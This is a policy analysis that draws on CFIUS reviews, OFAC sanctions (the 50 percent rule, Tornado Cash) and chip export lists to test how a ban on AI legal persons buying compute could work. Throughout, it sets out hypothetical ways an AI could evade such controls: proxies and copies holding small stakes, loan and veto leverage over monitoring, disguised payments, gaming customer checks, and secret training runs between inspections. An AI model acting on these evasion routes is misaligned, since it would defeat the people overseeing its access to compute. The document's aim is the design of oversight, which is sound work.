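A company would need to know which of its shareholders were AI systems. The FCC has had to relax its counting methods for companies with publicly traded shares because these companies struggle to find out how many of their shareholders are foreign. The airline statute offers a partial solution by requiring Americans to hold at least 75% of the votes, instead of limiting foreigners to 25%. If a data-centre company had to show that identified humans held at least 75% of its votes, shares with an unknown owner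 would count against it. This rule would catch an AI that hid its identity, but not one that used a human proxy.

### Shares without votes, loans and vetoes

An ownership limit can treat voting and non-voting shares differently. Non-voting shares would let an AI legal person earn dividends from a data centre without deciding how the centre's chips were used. They would also give it something to lose if property rights collapsed, which is Assadi's main reason for favouring AI property. The dividends could pay for rented compute, but so could income from any other business.

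The Department of Transportation allows multiplying out only where foreign investors show no incentive or ability to control the airline and none holds more than a very small interest. These conditions suggest how to define a passive investor. Copies of an AI could get around the size limit, since hundreds of them could each hold a tiny stake and still act as one investor. It would also be hard to show that they had no incentive for control, because almost any AI that wanted more compute would have a reason to influence a company that owned some.

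Loans can give an investor power over a company even when the law limits its shareholding. Suppose a data-centre company has raised $20 million by selling shares and $80 million in loans. An AI legal person that bought 10% of the shares and made all the loans would have supplied 82% of the money. If the company could not borrow elsewhere, the AI could demand processing time as a condition of the next loan. A limit on the AI's share of total funding would cover this case, and the law could require notice of new loans, as the Department did with Virgin. The law would also have to stop an AI lender from taking the chips if the company failed to repay.

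A veto can give a shareholder more control than a large block of votes. An AI legal person with 2% of a data-centre company might have a contractual right to block new owners, new monitoring software or a plan to shut down some of the chips. Humans would still own almost all of the company, but they could not restrict the AI's access to the chips without its consent. A ban could make such clauses unenforceable, though an AI that ran the company's software might be able to keep its access without them.

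A voting trust would let AI legal persons keep ordinary shares while a human trustee voted them. Under the Virgin America conditions, directors with no ties to Virgin had to approve the trustee. When Virgin's interests conflicted with those of the American shareholders, the trustee had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so that its votes could not change the result. This rule would be especially useful for an AI's shares, because it leaves the trustee no choice that the AI could pay to influence.

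## What case-by-case review of foreign investment shows

Most American industries have no fixed limit on foreign ownership. A foreigner can buy a whole chip designer or data-centre company unless the government objects to the deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, has examined such deals since 1975. A legislature could set up a similar body to decide whether to allow each purchase of compute, weapons or infrastructure by an AI legal person.

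### How a review works

Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power, used or not, to decide important matters for a company. The definition sets no minimum ownership percentage, and the power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together.

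The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended review to some investments that do not give the foreign investor control, including certain stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also extended review to purchases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites.

Filing with CFIUS is mostly voluntary. It is compulsory for some investments in makers of critical technologies, and for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. Other companies file because approval gives them a "safe harbour", which means CFIUS and the president will not reopen the deal unless someone lied or seriously broke the conditions. If the companies don't file, CFIUS can start a review itself, even after the sale.

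The timetable is as follows:

1. The companies send either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, after which it may clear the deal or ask for a full notice.
2. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days.
3. If CFIUS needs longer, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If no conditions would remove the risk and the companies will not drop the deal, CFIUS can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

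These steps take at most 120 days from the start of the review, but companies can start the period over by withdrawing their notice and filing again. Government shutdowns also pause the deadlines, and CFIUS reported that recent lapses in funding had paused them for more than 120 days in total.

### What happened to the deals filed in 2025

The newest annual figures, which CFIUS released in August 2026, show how seldom a case reaches the president:

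| Cases filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All cases | 347 |
| Short declarations | 140 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Investigations | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices that the companies refiled | 51 |
| Deals abandoned because of security concerns | 7 |
| Deals cleared with a mitigation agreement (a set of binding conditions) | 15 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

CFIUS cleared 67% of cases within the first 30 or 45 days. Presidents decided only nine of 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025. The threat of refusal affects more cases than these nine, because most companies that face refusal accept conditions or give up before the president decides. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) notes that withdrawals and abandonments rose in 2025 although the number of filings was stable. Companies withdrew 28% of notices after an investigation had begun, up from 23% the year before.

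The figures do not show how often CFIUS was right, because the law keeps filings confidential and nobody publishes a record of how approved owners behaved afterwards. Buyers with something to hide may not file. CFIUS identified thousands of possible unfiled deals in 2025 from tips, news reports, commercial databases and other sources. It looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings.

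### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation bought four companies that had permits to build wind farms in Oregon. Its owners were two Chinese nationals, both senior figures in Sany, a Chinese manufacturing group that makes wind turbines. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace over a Navy training and bombing range. Ralls moved the one site inside the airspace at the Navy's request, but the new site was also inside it.

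Ralls notified CFIUS only in June, after the purchase. On 25 July CFIUS ordered it to stop building, clear its stored equipment within five days and stay off the sites. A week later CFIUS also barred it from selling the companies until it had removed everything, including the concrete foundations. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell within 90 days.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), neither the committee nor the president told Ralls what evidence they had. Government lawyers conceded that other foreigners owned turbines near the same airspace.

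Ralls sued. A lower court dismissed the case because Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the president might object, and could have asked CFIUS first. The appeals court disagreed. It held that Ralls had full property rights from the day the purchase went through, and the Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. The president therefore had to let Ralls see the unclassified evidence and answer it before ordering Ralls to sell.

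The victory was narrow, since the government could still withhold classified evidence and the judges would not consider whether the wind farms endangered national security (Wakeman, *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, 2014). CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages of documents that November (Mayer Brown, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, 2014). The two sides settled in 2015, and CFIUS let Ralls sell its development rights to a named investor (Martin, *CFIUS*, 2015).

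An AI legal person that already owned chips might claim the same protection. Even if courts held that an AI was not a "person" under the Constitution, a company it owned could sue, as Ralls did. Showing the evidence to an AI buyer would also be riskier than showing it to a wind-farm company. If the documents revealed how officials had discovered the AI's plans, the AI and its copies could hide later plans better.

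Requiring approval before a purchase would avoid much of this, because a buyer that doesn't yet own the chips has no property for the government to take. Wakeman noted that CFIUS could adopt such a requirement, and warned that the ruling might otherwise encourage companies to finish their deals before filing.

### MineOne and the computers near the missile base

In June 2022 MineOne, a group of companies with mostly Chinese owners, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses Minuteman III nuclear missiles. MineOne equipped the site for cryptocurrency mining, which uses large numbers of specialised computers.

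MineOne did not notify CFIUS of the purchase until a member of the public had sent in a tip and CFIUS had investigated, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024). CFIUS was concerned that the site was very close to the base and that some of the equipment came from abroad and might be capable of surveillance. By law, CFIUS may accept conditions only if they would be effective and it could verify and monitor them. It decided that no agreement with MineOne would pass that test.

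In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and remove the equipment. The company had 120 days to find a buyer the government approved, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* notes that this was the first presidential order against a real-estate deal.

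The case shows that a government can make an owner dismantle a computing facility. The government objected to where the machines were and what information they might collect, so the case is not evidence that CFIUS limits compute.

The delay is more worrying for an AI ban than the outcome. The order came 23 months after the purchase. If an AI legal person bought a data centre to train a successor, the training might take only a few months, and a forced sale would not undo it.

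### Conditions in place of refusal

Many of the conditions that CFIUS imposes would make sense for a data-centre company with an AI investor. In 2025 they included:

- keeping computer networks separate
- limiting who could enter facilities or use certain technology
- restricting communication between the investor and the business
- requiring approval before the investor increased its stake

CFIUS also has to check that companies comply with its conditions. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. At that rate, the average company would get a visit about once every six years. Audits, regular reports and remote inspections partly make up for the infrequent visits, but an AI could break its conditions and train several successors between them.

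A proxy agreement goes further by taking most control of a company away from its owner. The US Defense Department uses these agreements for foreign-owned contractors that handle classified work. The foreign owner keeps its shares and profits but gives its voting rights to government-approved American citizens with security clearances. These proxy holders run the company independently, and the owner has a say only in a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the business.

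An AI legal person could own a data-centre company under the same kind of proxy agreement. The agreement would fail if the proxy holders relied on the AI for advice, or if the company used software that the AI could alter. It would therefore have to cover the company's code as well as its shares.

A golden share lets a government veto particular company decisions. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June, on conditions that included a golden share for the US government. The share lets the president block actions such as closing certain plants, shifting production abroad or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

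A government could take a golden share in any data-centre company with AI investors and use it to block an expansion or the removal of monitoring software. But a veto works only on decisions that somebody has to submit for approval. Moving a steel mill takes years and is hard to hide, whereas an AI with access to the chips could start a forbidden training run without consulting the board.

How strict the conditions are depends partly on who can impose them. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* argues that companies used to have some bargaining power because CFIUS could force terms on them only with the president's backing, which was hard to get. CFIUS then began to assert a power to issue orders itself, which left it little reason to compromise. Because the Ralls case settled, no court ruled on whether CFIUS had that power. A law on AI buyers could state plainly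 that the reviewer may impose conditions, so a wealthy AI could not hold out for weaker ones.

### Recent changes in the United States and Europe

American policy now treats foreign investors less equally. In February 2025 President Trump called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and a fast track for investors from allied countries. CFIUS has since been testing a Known Investor Program, in which frequent filers answer a long questionnaire before they propose a deal. It asked for public comments in February 2026, and *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the programme should start in 2027. CFIUS also set up its own office of scientists, engineers and data specialists in 2025. A body that reviewed AI buyers would need many more of these specialists.

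In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow a foreign investment. A 2019 regulation let the European Commission and other member countries comment on a government's cases, but did not require any country to screen investments. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that requires every member country to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including some AI and chip technologies. The revision also covers investments by foreign-controlled EU companies. A similar minimum standard would help with screening purchases by AIs, since an AI refused in one country could otherwise buy its chips in another and use them over the internet.

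The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. In listed fields, which include AI and data infrastructure, a buyer must get approval before its stake in a company passes 25%, and a deal without approval is void. Under a law like this, officials would not first have to find out whether the buyer was an AI, because every buyer would have to apply. An AI that avoided review would get no legal title, although it might keep using the company's chips until someone cut off its access.

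### When a rule is better than a review

CFIUS applies a standard rather than a rule. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves officials to work out the details when they judge a case.

In Kaplow's analysis, a rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because legislators have to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because officials have to study every case and people have to guess what it requires or pay for advice. A rule is therefore better when similar cases come up often, and a standard is better when cases are few and varied. CFIUS handles a few hundred deals a year, in fields from mining to software. Chip orders from AI legal persons would probably be far more numerous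 and more alike, which favours a rule. A rule would save less if legislators had to keep lowering the limit as better software got more out of each chip.

Kaplow does not assume that standards are more accurate, since a detailed rule can draw finer distinctions than an official applying a vague standard. But a simple cap on chips would stop the AI that only looks for primes from buying a data centre, and would let a more dangerous system buy just under the limit. A reviewer with good enough information about the buyer could avoid both mistakes.

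Case-by-case reviews are harder to predict than fixed limits. The Treasury said of both Ralls and MineOne that the decision applied only to that transaction, so other investors could learn little from either. This uncertainty makes it harder for an AI to structure a purchase to fall just within the limit, but it also weakens the case for AI property rights, which depends on AI systems expecting to keep what they own.

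Reviews also give buyers more chances to lobby. Companies lobby over a rule mainly while legislators are writing or amending it, but they can lobby over every review. In the U.S. Steel case, two presidents reached opposite decisions within six months, after Nippon Steel had promised billions of dollars of investment. The second decision may have been better because it came with stronger conditions. Still, an AI legal person that was wealthy and skilled at persuasion would much prefer case-by-case review to a fixed numerical limit.

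### The caseload

Suppose that there were 100,000 AI legal persons and each made one reviewable purchase a year. That would be about 288 times the 347 cases that CFIUS handled in 2025. If officials treated them as CFIUS treated those cases, each year would bring:

- about 4,300 new mitigation agreements, 18 times as many as the 234 agreements and sets of conditions that CFIUS now monitors in total
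- about 580 presidential decisions, or more than one a day

The number of AI legal persons is invented, and it could easily be too low, because an AI can copy itself in minutes. Routine chip orders would be simpler to review than company takeovers, though, and AI tools could do much of the paperwork. But a reviewer who relied on them would need to be sure that the tools did not share the buyer's goals, particularly if the tools and the buyer were versions of the same model.

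### Combining a ban with review

A legislature could save its reviewers for the purchases where judgement is most useful. The limits in this example are purely illustrative:

| Chips an AI legal person would control after the purchase | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Free to buy |
| 11 to 1,000 | Approval needed before the purchase |
| More than 1,000 | Banned |

If 1% of the 100,000 purchases fell in the middle band, reviewers would have 1,000 cases a year, about three times as many as CFIUS. The caseload would exceed CFIUS's if more than one purchase in 288 needed approval.

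The limits would have to apply to the combined holdings of an AI and its copies, including rented chips. CFIUS already considers whether an investor has made several acquisitions in one industry, but it can count only the purchases it knows about.

A duty to report small purchases would help, and it would cost less than reviewing them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule on American investment abroad, would bar Americans from making certain investments in foreign companies that work on "prohibited technologies" and require them to notify the Treasury of certain others. Reports of AI buyers' purchases in the lowest band could show officials that many small orders were going to the same model.

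### What a reviewer would need to know about an AI

The Known Investor Program gives some idea of what to ask. Under the proposed criteria, an investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean record of compliance and limited ties to hostile countries through its ownership, management, staff and suppliers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026). The equivalent questions for an AI legal person would include:

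- Which version of which model is it, and who can change its weights?
- How many copies and close relatives does it have, and what compute do they already control?
- Who pays for it, and who gives it instructions?
- What would the new chips run, and who could check?

A review's findings about an AI could go out of date quickly. CFIUS's safe harbour depends on an investor staying much the same from year to year. Approval for an AI would have to lapse whenever retraining changed its weights, which would make its property rights less secure.

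Even with full answers, the reviewer would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. A president may block a foreign purchase on credible evidence that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security. If nobody can be sure what an AI wants, there will nearly always be some evidence that it might do harm. A strict reviewer would therefore refuse almost every application, and one who required proof of bad intentions would approve almost all of them.

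The test that CFIUS applied to conditions in the MineOne case would be easier to use, because it depends on whether officials can check compliance. A reviewer could let an AI legal person buy chips only if an outside inspector could see what the chips were running and shut them down.

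## What economic sanctions show about duties on sellers

American economic sanctions put duties on everyone a buyer might deal with, whereas CFIUS examines buyers one deal at a time. Once the government has named a person, banks, landlords and chip sellers must refuse that person's business or risk a penalty. This is an attractive way to enforce a ban on acquisitions by AI legal persons, because they would be hard to punish, while sellers have money to lose and managers who can go to prison.

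### How blocking works

Blocking sanctions are the strictest kind. Most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and they work as follows:

1. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Each new threat needs a new declaration.
2. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) designates people and organisations, which means adding them to a public list.
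3. Any American who holds property in which a designated person has an interest must freeze it. The designated person still owns the property but cannot sell, move or use it.
4. Americans must also stop dealing with the designated person.
5. OFAC can license a deal that would otherwise be illegal, and a designated person can ask to come off the list.

Civil liability is strict, so a seller can owe a penalty even if it didn't know the customer was on the list, according to JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a company that sold a designated person $40 million of chips could owe $80 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations.

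Strict liability would close the gap that gun law leaves when a straw buyer has no reason to suspect who the real buyer is.

Sanctions also cover renting. Judge Don Willett noted in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), a case about cryptocurrency software, that OFAC's definition of property includes leases, contracts and "services of any nature whatsoever". A cloud company that rented a designated person an hour of processing time would break the law just as a chip seller would. Export controls, by contrast, needed a separate rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued that rule in November (BIS, 2026).

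The president could not use the existing statute against every AI legal person. The U.S. Code limits the blocking power to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An AI legal person created under American law might not be foreign, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

Full blocking would also be far harsher than an asset-class ban. An AI whose accounts were frozen could not pay for the chips it runs on, so designation might effectively shut it down. The statute generally exempts donations of food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve human suffering. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be a licence to buy enough processing time to keep running.

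### Sanctions on part of a person's trade

Sectoral sanctions are a closer model. In 2014 the United States restricted certain kinds of new financing for named Russian banks and energy companies, as well as the supply of certain oil-exploration technology. Americans could still do other business with the named firms. Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Raises Bar on Corporate Compliance Obligations* calls these sanctions "a set of limited restrictions".

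An asset-class ban would have the same form as a sectoral sanction, which covers only the dealings it names. An AI legal person could hire an accountant or buy an office building, but nobody could sell it a power station. The ban would therefore have to name rentals and loans as well as sales.

Sectoral sanctions are harder for sellers to follow than full blocking. A bank can refuse every payment for a blocked person, but under sectoral sanctions it has to find out what each payment is for. An AI could describe a payment for chips as a consulting fee, and the bank would see only the amount and the recipient.

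### The 50 percent rule

A designated person could try to avoid sanctions by trading through a company that is not on the sanctions list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, such a company is still blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it. Since 2014 OFAC has explicitly added together the stakes of different blocked owners, even if each is a minority shareholder.

The rule also covers ownership through other companies. In OFAC's own example, a blocked person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of a second, and both are blocked. The chain below starts with two blocked persons, X and Y, who own 30% each of a company called Alder:

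| Company | Owners | Share held by blocked owners | Blocked? | Share that X and Y own after multiplying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | X 30%, Y 30%, others 40% | 60% | Yes | 60% |
| Birch | Alder 50%, others 50% | 50% | Yes | 30% |
| Cedar | Birch 40%, others 60% | 40% | No | 12% |

Neither X nor Y alone owns enough of Alder to block it. OFAC treats Alder's whole stake in Birch as blocked, so Birch is blocked even though X and Y's combined share of it is only 30%. If another blocked person bought 10% of Cedar, Cedar would be blocked too.

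A small change in ownership at the top can also keep the whole chain from being blocked. If X had genuinely sold 11% of Alder to an outsider before being designated, blocked persons would own only 49% of Alder, and none of the three companies would be blocked.

Applied to an asset-class ban, the rule would stop companies mostly owned by AI legal persons from buying chips, so an AI could not get around the ban by setting up a subsidiary. But a publicly traded data-centre company might lose its right to buy chips because unrelated AI investors had bought half its shares. Its suppliers would have to keep track of its shareholders.

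The rule is based on ownership, not control, so an AI that owned 10% of a company and ran all its software would not cause the company to be blocked. Some sanctions do cover control. The sanctions on Iran, for example, apply to entities that its government owns *or* controls, according to National Law Review's *OFAC Issues New Guidance*.

OFAC has recently put more weight on control in other programmes too. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that a blocked person may give up property on paper but keep an interest in it. One sanctioned oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust for his wife and went on flying in it. The warning signs include:

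- a price that an unrelated buyer would not have agreed to
- a transfer to a relative or close associate
- a transfer shortly before or after designation
- the blocked person's continued involvement in using or managing the property

The guidance does not have the force of law, but Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that it erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. A similar list for AI legal persons would have to treat copies of the seller as close associates. It should also cover whose software still runs the data centre after the sale. An AI that knew the list could avoid the more obvious signs by selling at a market price to a stranger who had secretly agreed to run its jobs.

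### The suspended rule for export lists

In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the 50 percent rule to export controls. BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. The Affiliates Rule applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on those lists, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

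The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China but covers all countries. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, noted that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. BIS then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries.

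As of December 2026, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary does not automatically face its parent's restrictions. The rule was in force too briefly to show whether it would have stopped much evasion. Its suspension shows that a government may trade away a restriction for reasons unrelated to how well it works. A ban on AI purchases would be safer in a statute than in a regulation that officials can suspend, particularly if the AI systems could lobby or had something to offer in return.

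### Tornado Cash

The most useful sanctions case for AI concerns Tornado Cash, software that nobody could switch off. It is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public network of computers that records cryptocurrency payments. Anyone can see which accounts paid which, but Tornado Cash makes the payments hard to trace. A user deposits, say, 100 units of cryptocurrency in a pool, receives a secret key, and later uses the key to withdraw 100 units to a different account. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

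A group of developers released the programs in 2019. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that made at least twenty of the programs, including the pools, permanently impossible to change or delete.

Criminals found the pools useful. According to figures Willett cites, nearly a quarter of the money sent to such services in 2022 was tied to laundering. The share of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency that passed through them rose from 21% in 2019 to more than 65% in 2021. OFAC had already sanctioned the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, but the pools had no check on who used them.

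OFAC designated Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 and replaced that with a broader designation in November. It treated Tornado Cash as an organisation run by its DAO, whose members could vote on some features but could not change the pools. Six users sued, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

The trial judge sided with the government, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. The government also argued that the programs were contracts or services, and the court rejected both arguments:

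- A contract needs at least two parties, and there was nobody on the other side of a deposit. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.
- The programs were tools for providing a service rather than a service themselves. The court relied partly on a dictionary definition of a service as human effort.

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes the Treasury as saying that the case raised "novel legal and policy issues". Government lawyers told the trial court that nothing was left to decide, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025). In April the judge still ruled that the designation had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash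 sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

The court noted that the pools' programs kept running while the sanctions were in force and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Lawful users, however, had to ask OFAC for a licence to recover theirs.

### If the software were a legal person

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could designate, or whether it had an "interest" in the pools. If the law had recognised Tornado Cash as a person, the first question would have been easy. The pools would still not have been property, because the court's reason was that nobody could own or control them.

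Legal personhood would matter more for everything else. An AI legal person's bank balance, shares and contracts would be ordinary property, which the government could freeze if the law allowed it. Chips are ordinary property too, and somebody always owns them. If an AI leased a rack of them, the lease would be an interest the government could block.

The contract argument would also turn out differently. An AI legal person could be the missing party to a contract, so an automated sale that it controlled could qualify as one. Defining a service as human effort would be more awkward, because a cloud company can rent out processing time without anyone doing anything. A ban should therefore explicitly cover automated services.

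Like the Tornado Cash developers, an AI legal person could still use a program that no one can change. It might put money into one that paid anyone who supplied processing time to a certain address. A court order could not stop the program, and after *Van Loon* the program might not count as property. The government could still penalise the suppliers, if it could find them.

It would probably find large suppliers more easily than small ones. The pools run on a network of independent computers that would keep working if any one owner left. An AI training a successor in a large data centre would depend on a single owner, and officials could order that owner to disconnect it.

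### Whether the duties work

Political scientists usually judge sanctions by whether a foreign government changes its policy. A ban on buying compute could succeed without changing what an AI wants, as long as the AI did not get the chips. A more useful measure for such a ban is how long designated persons keep their access to American markets after they are sanctioned.

The Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov kept his for years. OFAC designated him in April 2018, but did not block Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust that held more than $1 billion for him, until June 2022. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three enforcement actions in 2025 against people and firms that had helped designated Russians:

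| Who paid | Amount | What OFAC found |
|---|---|---|
| GVA Capital, a venture capital firm | $215,988,868 | It managed an investment for Kerimov through his nephew |
| IPI Partners, a private equity firm | $11,485,352 | It accepted and kept investments that senior staff knew came from Kerimov |
| A lawyer and former US official | $1,092,000 | They ran a trust in which a sanctioned Russian kept control through a proxy |

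GVA kept managing the investment until May 2021, and IPI's apparent violations lasted four years. These cases show that a proxy can keep a designated person in business for years, even when the intermediary knows who is behind the proxy. Since OFAC discovered both cases, they can't show how many others it missed or how many firms turned Kerimov away.

When OFAC finally blocked Heritage Trust, the money was still there to freeze, but freezing an AI's assets after four years would not undo the training it had done by then.

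The penalties may affect other firms more. Paul, Weiss's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* describes a wider campaign against "gatekeepers" outside banking, such as investment firms, property companies and lawyers. An AI legal person would need the same kinds of gatekeepers to set up companies and hide its purchases.

### Lawful customers turned away

The same penalties give firms a reason to refuse customers they could lawfully serve, which is known as over-compliance. Suppose a bank makes $500 a year from a small account and expects the maximum penalty of $377,700 for a mistake. A chance of about one in 755 of incurring that penalty each year would cancel out the profit. Checking the customer properly might also cost more than $500. In either case, the bank would do better to close the account.

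Legal advice does not remove the risk. GVA, IPI and the lawyer had all received advice that the property in question was not blocked, and IPI also had written assurances that the investor was neither sanctioned nor acting for anyone who was. All three had personal dealings that should have made them suspicious. A seller without such dealings would face less risk, but a cautious one might not want to count on that.

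The statute adds to the imbalance by protecting people from lawsuits over what they do, or decline to do, in good faith to comply with it. A bank may owe a penalty if it wrongly accepts a customer but may owe nothing if it wrongly refuses one. Refused customers may never learn why, so over-compliance is hard to count.

AI legal persons would be especially exposed to sellers refusing more business than the law requires. They would be new customers with few people to complain on their behalf. A bank could not easily tell whether an AI's payment would end up buying chips, so it might refuse all AI customers. An electricity company or an ordinary computer shop might do the same. A ban on three kinds of asset could then exclude AI legal persons from most trade.

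Widespread refusals to deal with AI systems would undermine the reason for giving them property rights. If half an AI's trading partners refused to deal with it, the 1,667 exchanges that peace requires in Salib and Goldstein's model would take about twice as long. An AI that could not open a bank account would also have more reason to use human proxies and untraceable payments, even for harmless purchases.

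A legislature could limit this by applying strict liability only to large sales or rentals of the banned assets. A bank that handled an AI's rent or wages would then face little risk of a penalty. For chip sellers and cloud companies, the law could waive the penalty if they had carried out a specified customer check. But the AI would know what the check involved and could prepare a human or a company to pass it. A seller that might be penalised even after carrying out the check would have more reason to keep asking questions.

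## What control lists show about defining the banned assets

A seller can refuse to sell a banned asset to an AI legal person only if it knows which assets the ban covers. Governments that control exports have dealt with the same problem for decades by writing long lists of goods. The history of these lists shows how precisely a law can describe a chip or a weapon, and how manufacturers respond.

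### How the lists work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, has one list of military goods and another of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The members update the lists by consensus, and each member writes them into its own law. In the United States, the State Department's Munitions List covers military goods in 21 categories, from firearms to warships. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories of mostly dual-use items.

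Each item on the Commerce Control List has a code. AI chips are 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. The same group, *Group A — Systems, Equipment & Components*, includes an entry for certain laboratory equipment. The drafters of these lists use several techniques:

- **Technical parameters** set the performance at which the controls begin.
- **Notes** explain how to measure an item or which other entries to check. In an older version of the list, *Category 4* told exporters to check computers that handle telecommunications against the telecommunications entries too. A 2020 amendment gave the entry for certain batteries a limit on "continuous power density" and added a note defining the term, according to the Federal Register (2020).
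- **The phrase "specially designed"** covers parts made for a listed item without naming every part. It can miss ordinary goods that somebody has adapted. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added "or modified" to an entry on shipping containers for military goods.
- **Catch-all clauses** cover unlisted items that the buyer will use for a forbidden purpose. An American exporter needs a licence to sell anything, even a laptop, if it knows that the buyer will use it to make biological weapons.

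A catch-all clause would stop a seller who knew that an AI legal person wanted ordinary computers to train a successor, but not a seller who believed the AI's false claim that they were for weather forecasting.

Sellers also find broad clauses hard to follow. A clause in the American chip rule of October 2022 covered any item elsewhere on the list that matched the performance of a controlled chip. Exporters complained that it was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One said the new rules affected tens of millions of products. The bureau replaced the clause with additions to nine named entries.

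### Measuring a chip

The main American measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, added up over the whole chip. Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit operations, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

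BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 (a gaming card) | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |

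The gaming card has a higher TPP than the A100, a data-centre chip. It is still worse for training large models, because it has less memory and exchanges data with other chips much more slowly.

### Chips designed to fall below the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on AI chips. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds. Nvidia reduced the chip's data link to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its TPP the same, and sold it in China as the A800. The company then slowed the H100's link in the same way to make the H800.

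A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some unlisted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the test of link speed. Since then a data-centre chip has been in the most restricted tier if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

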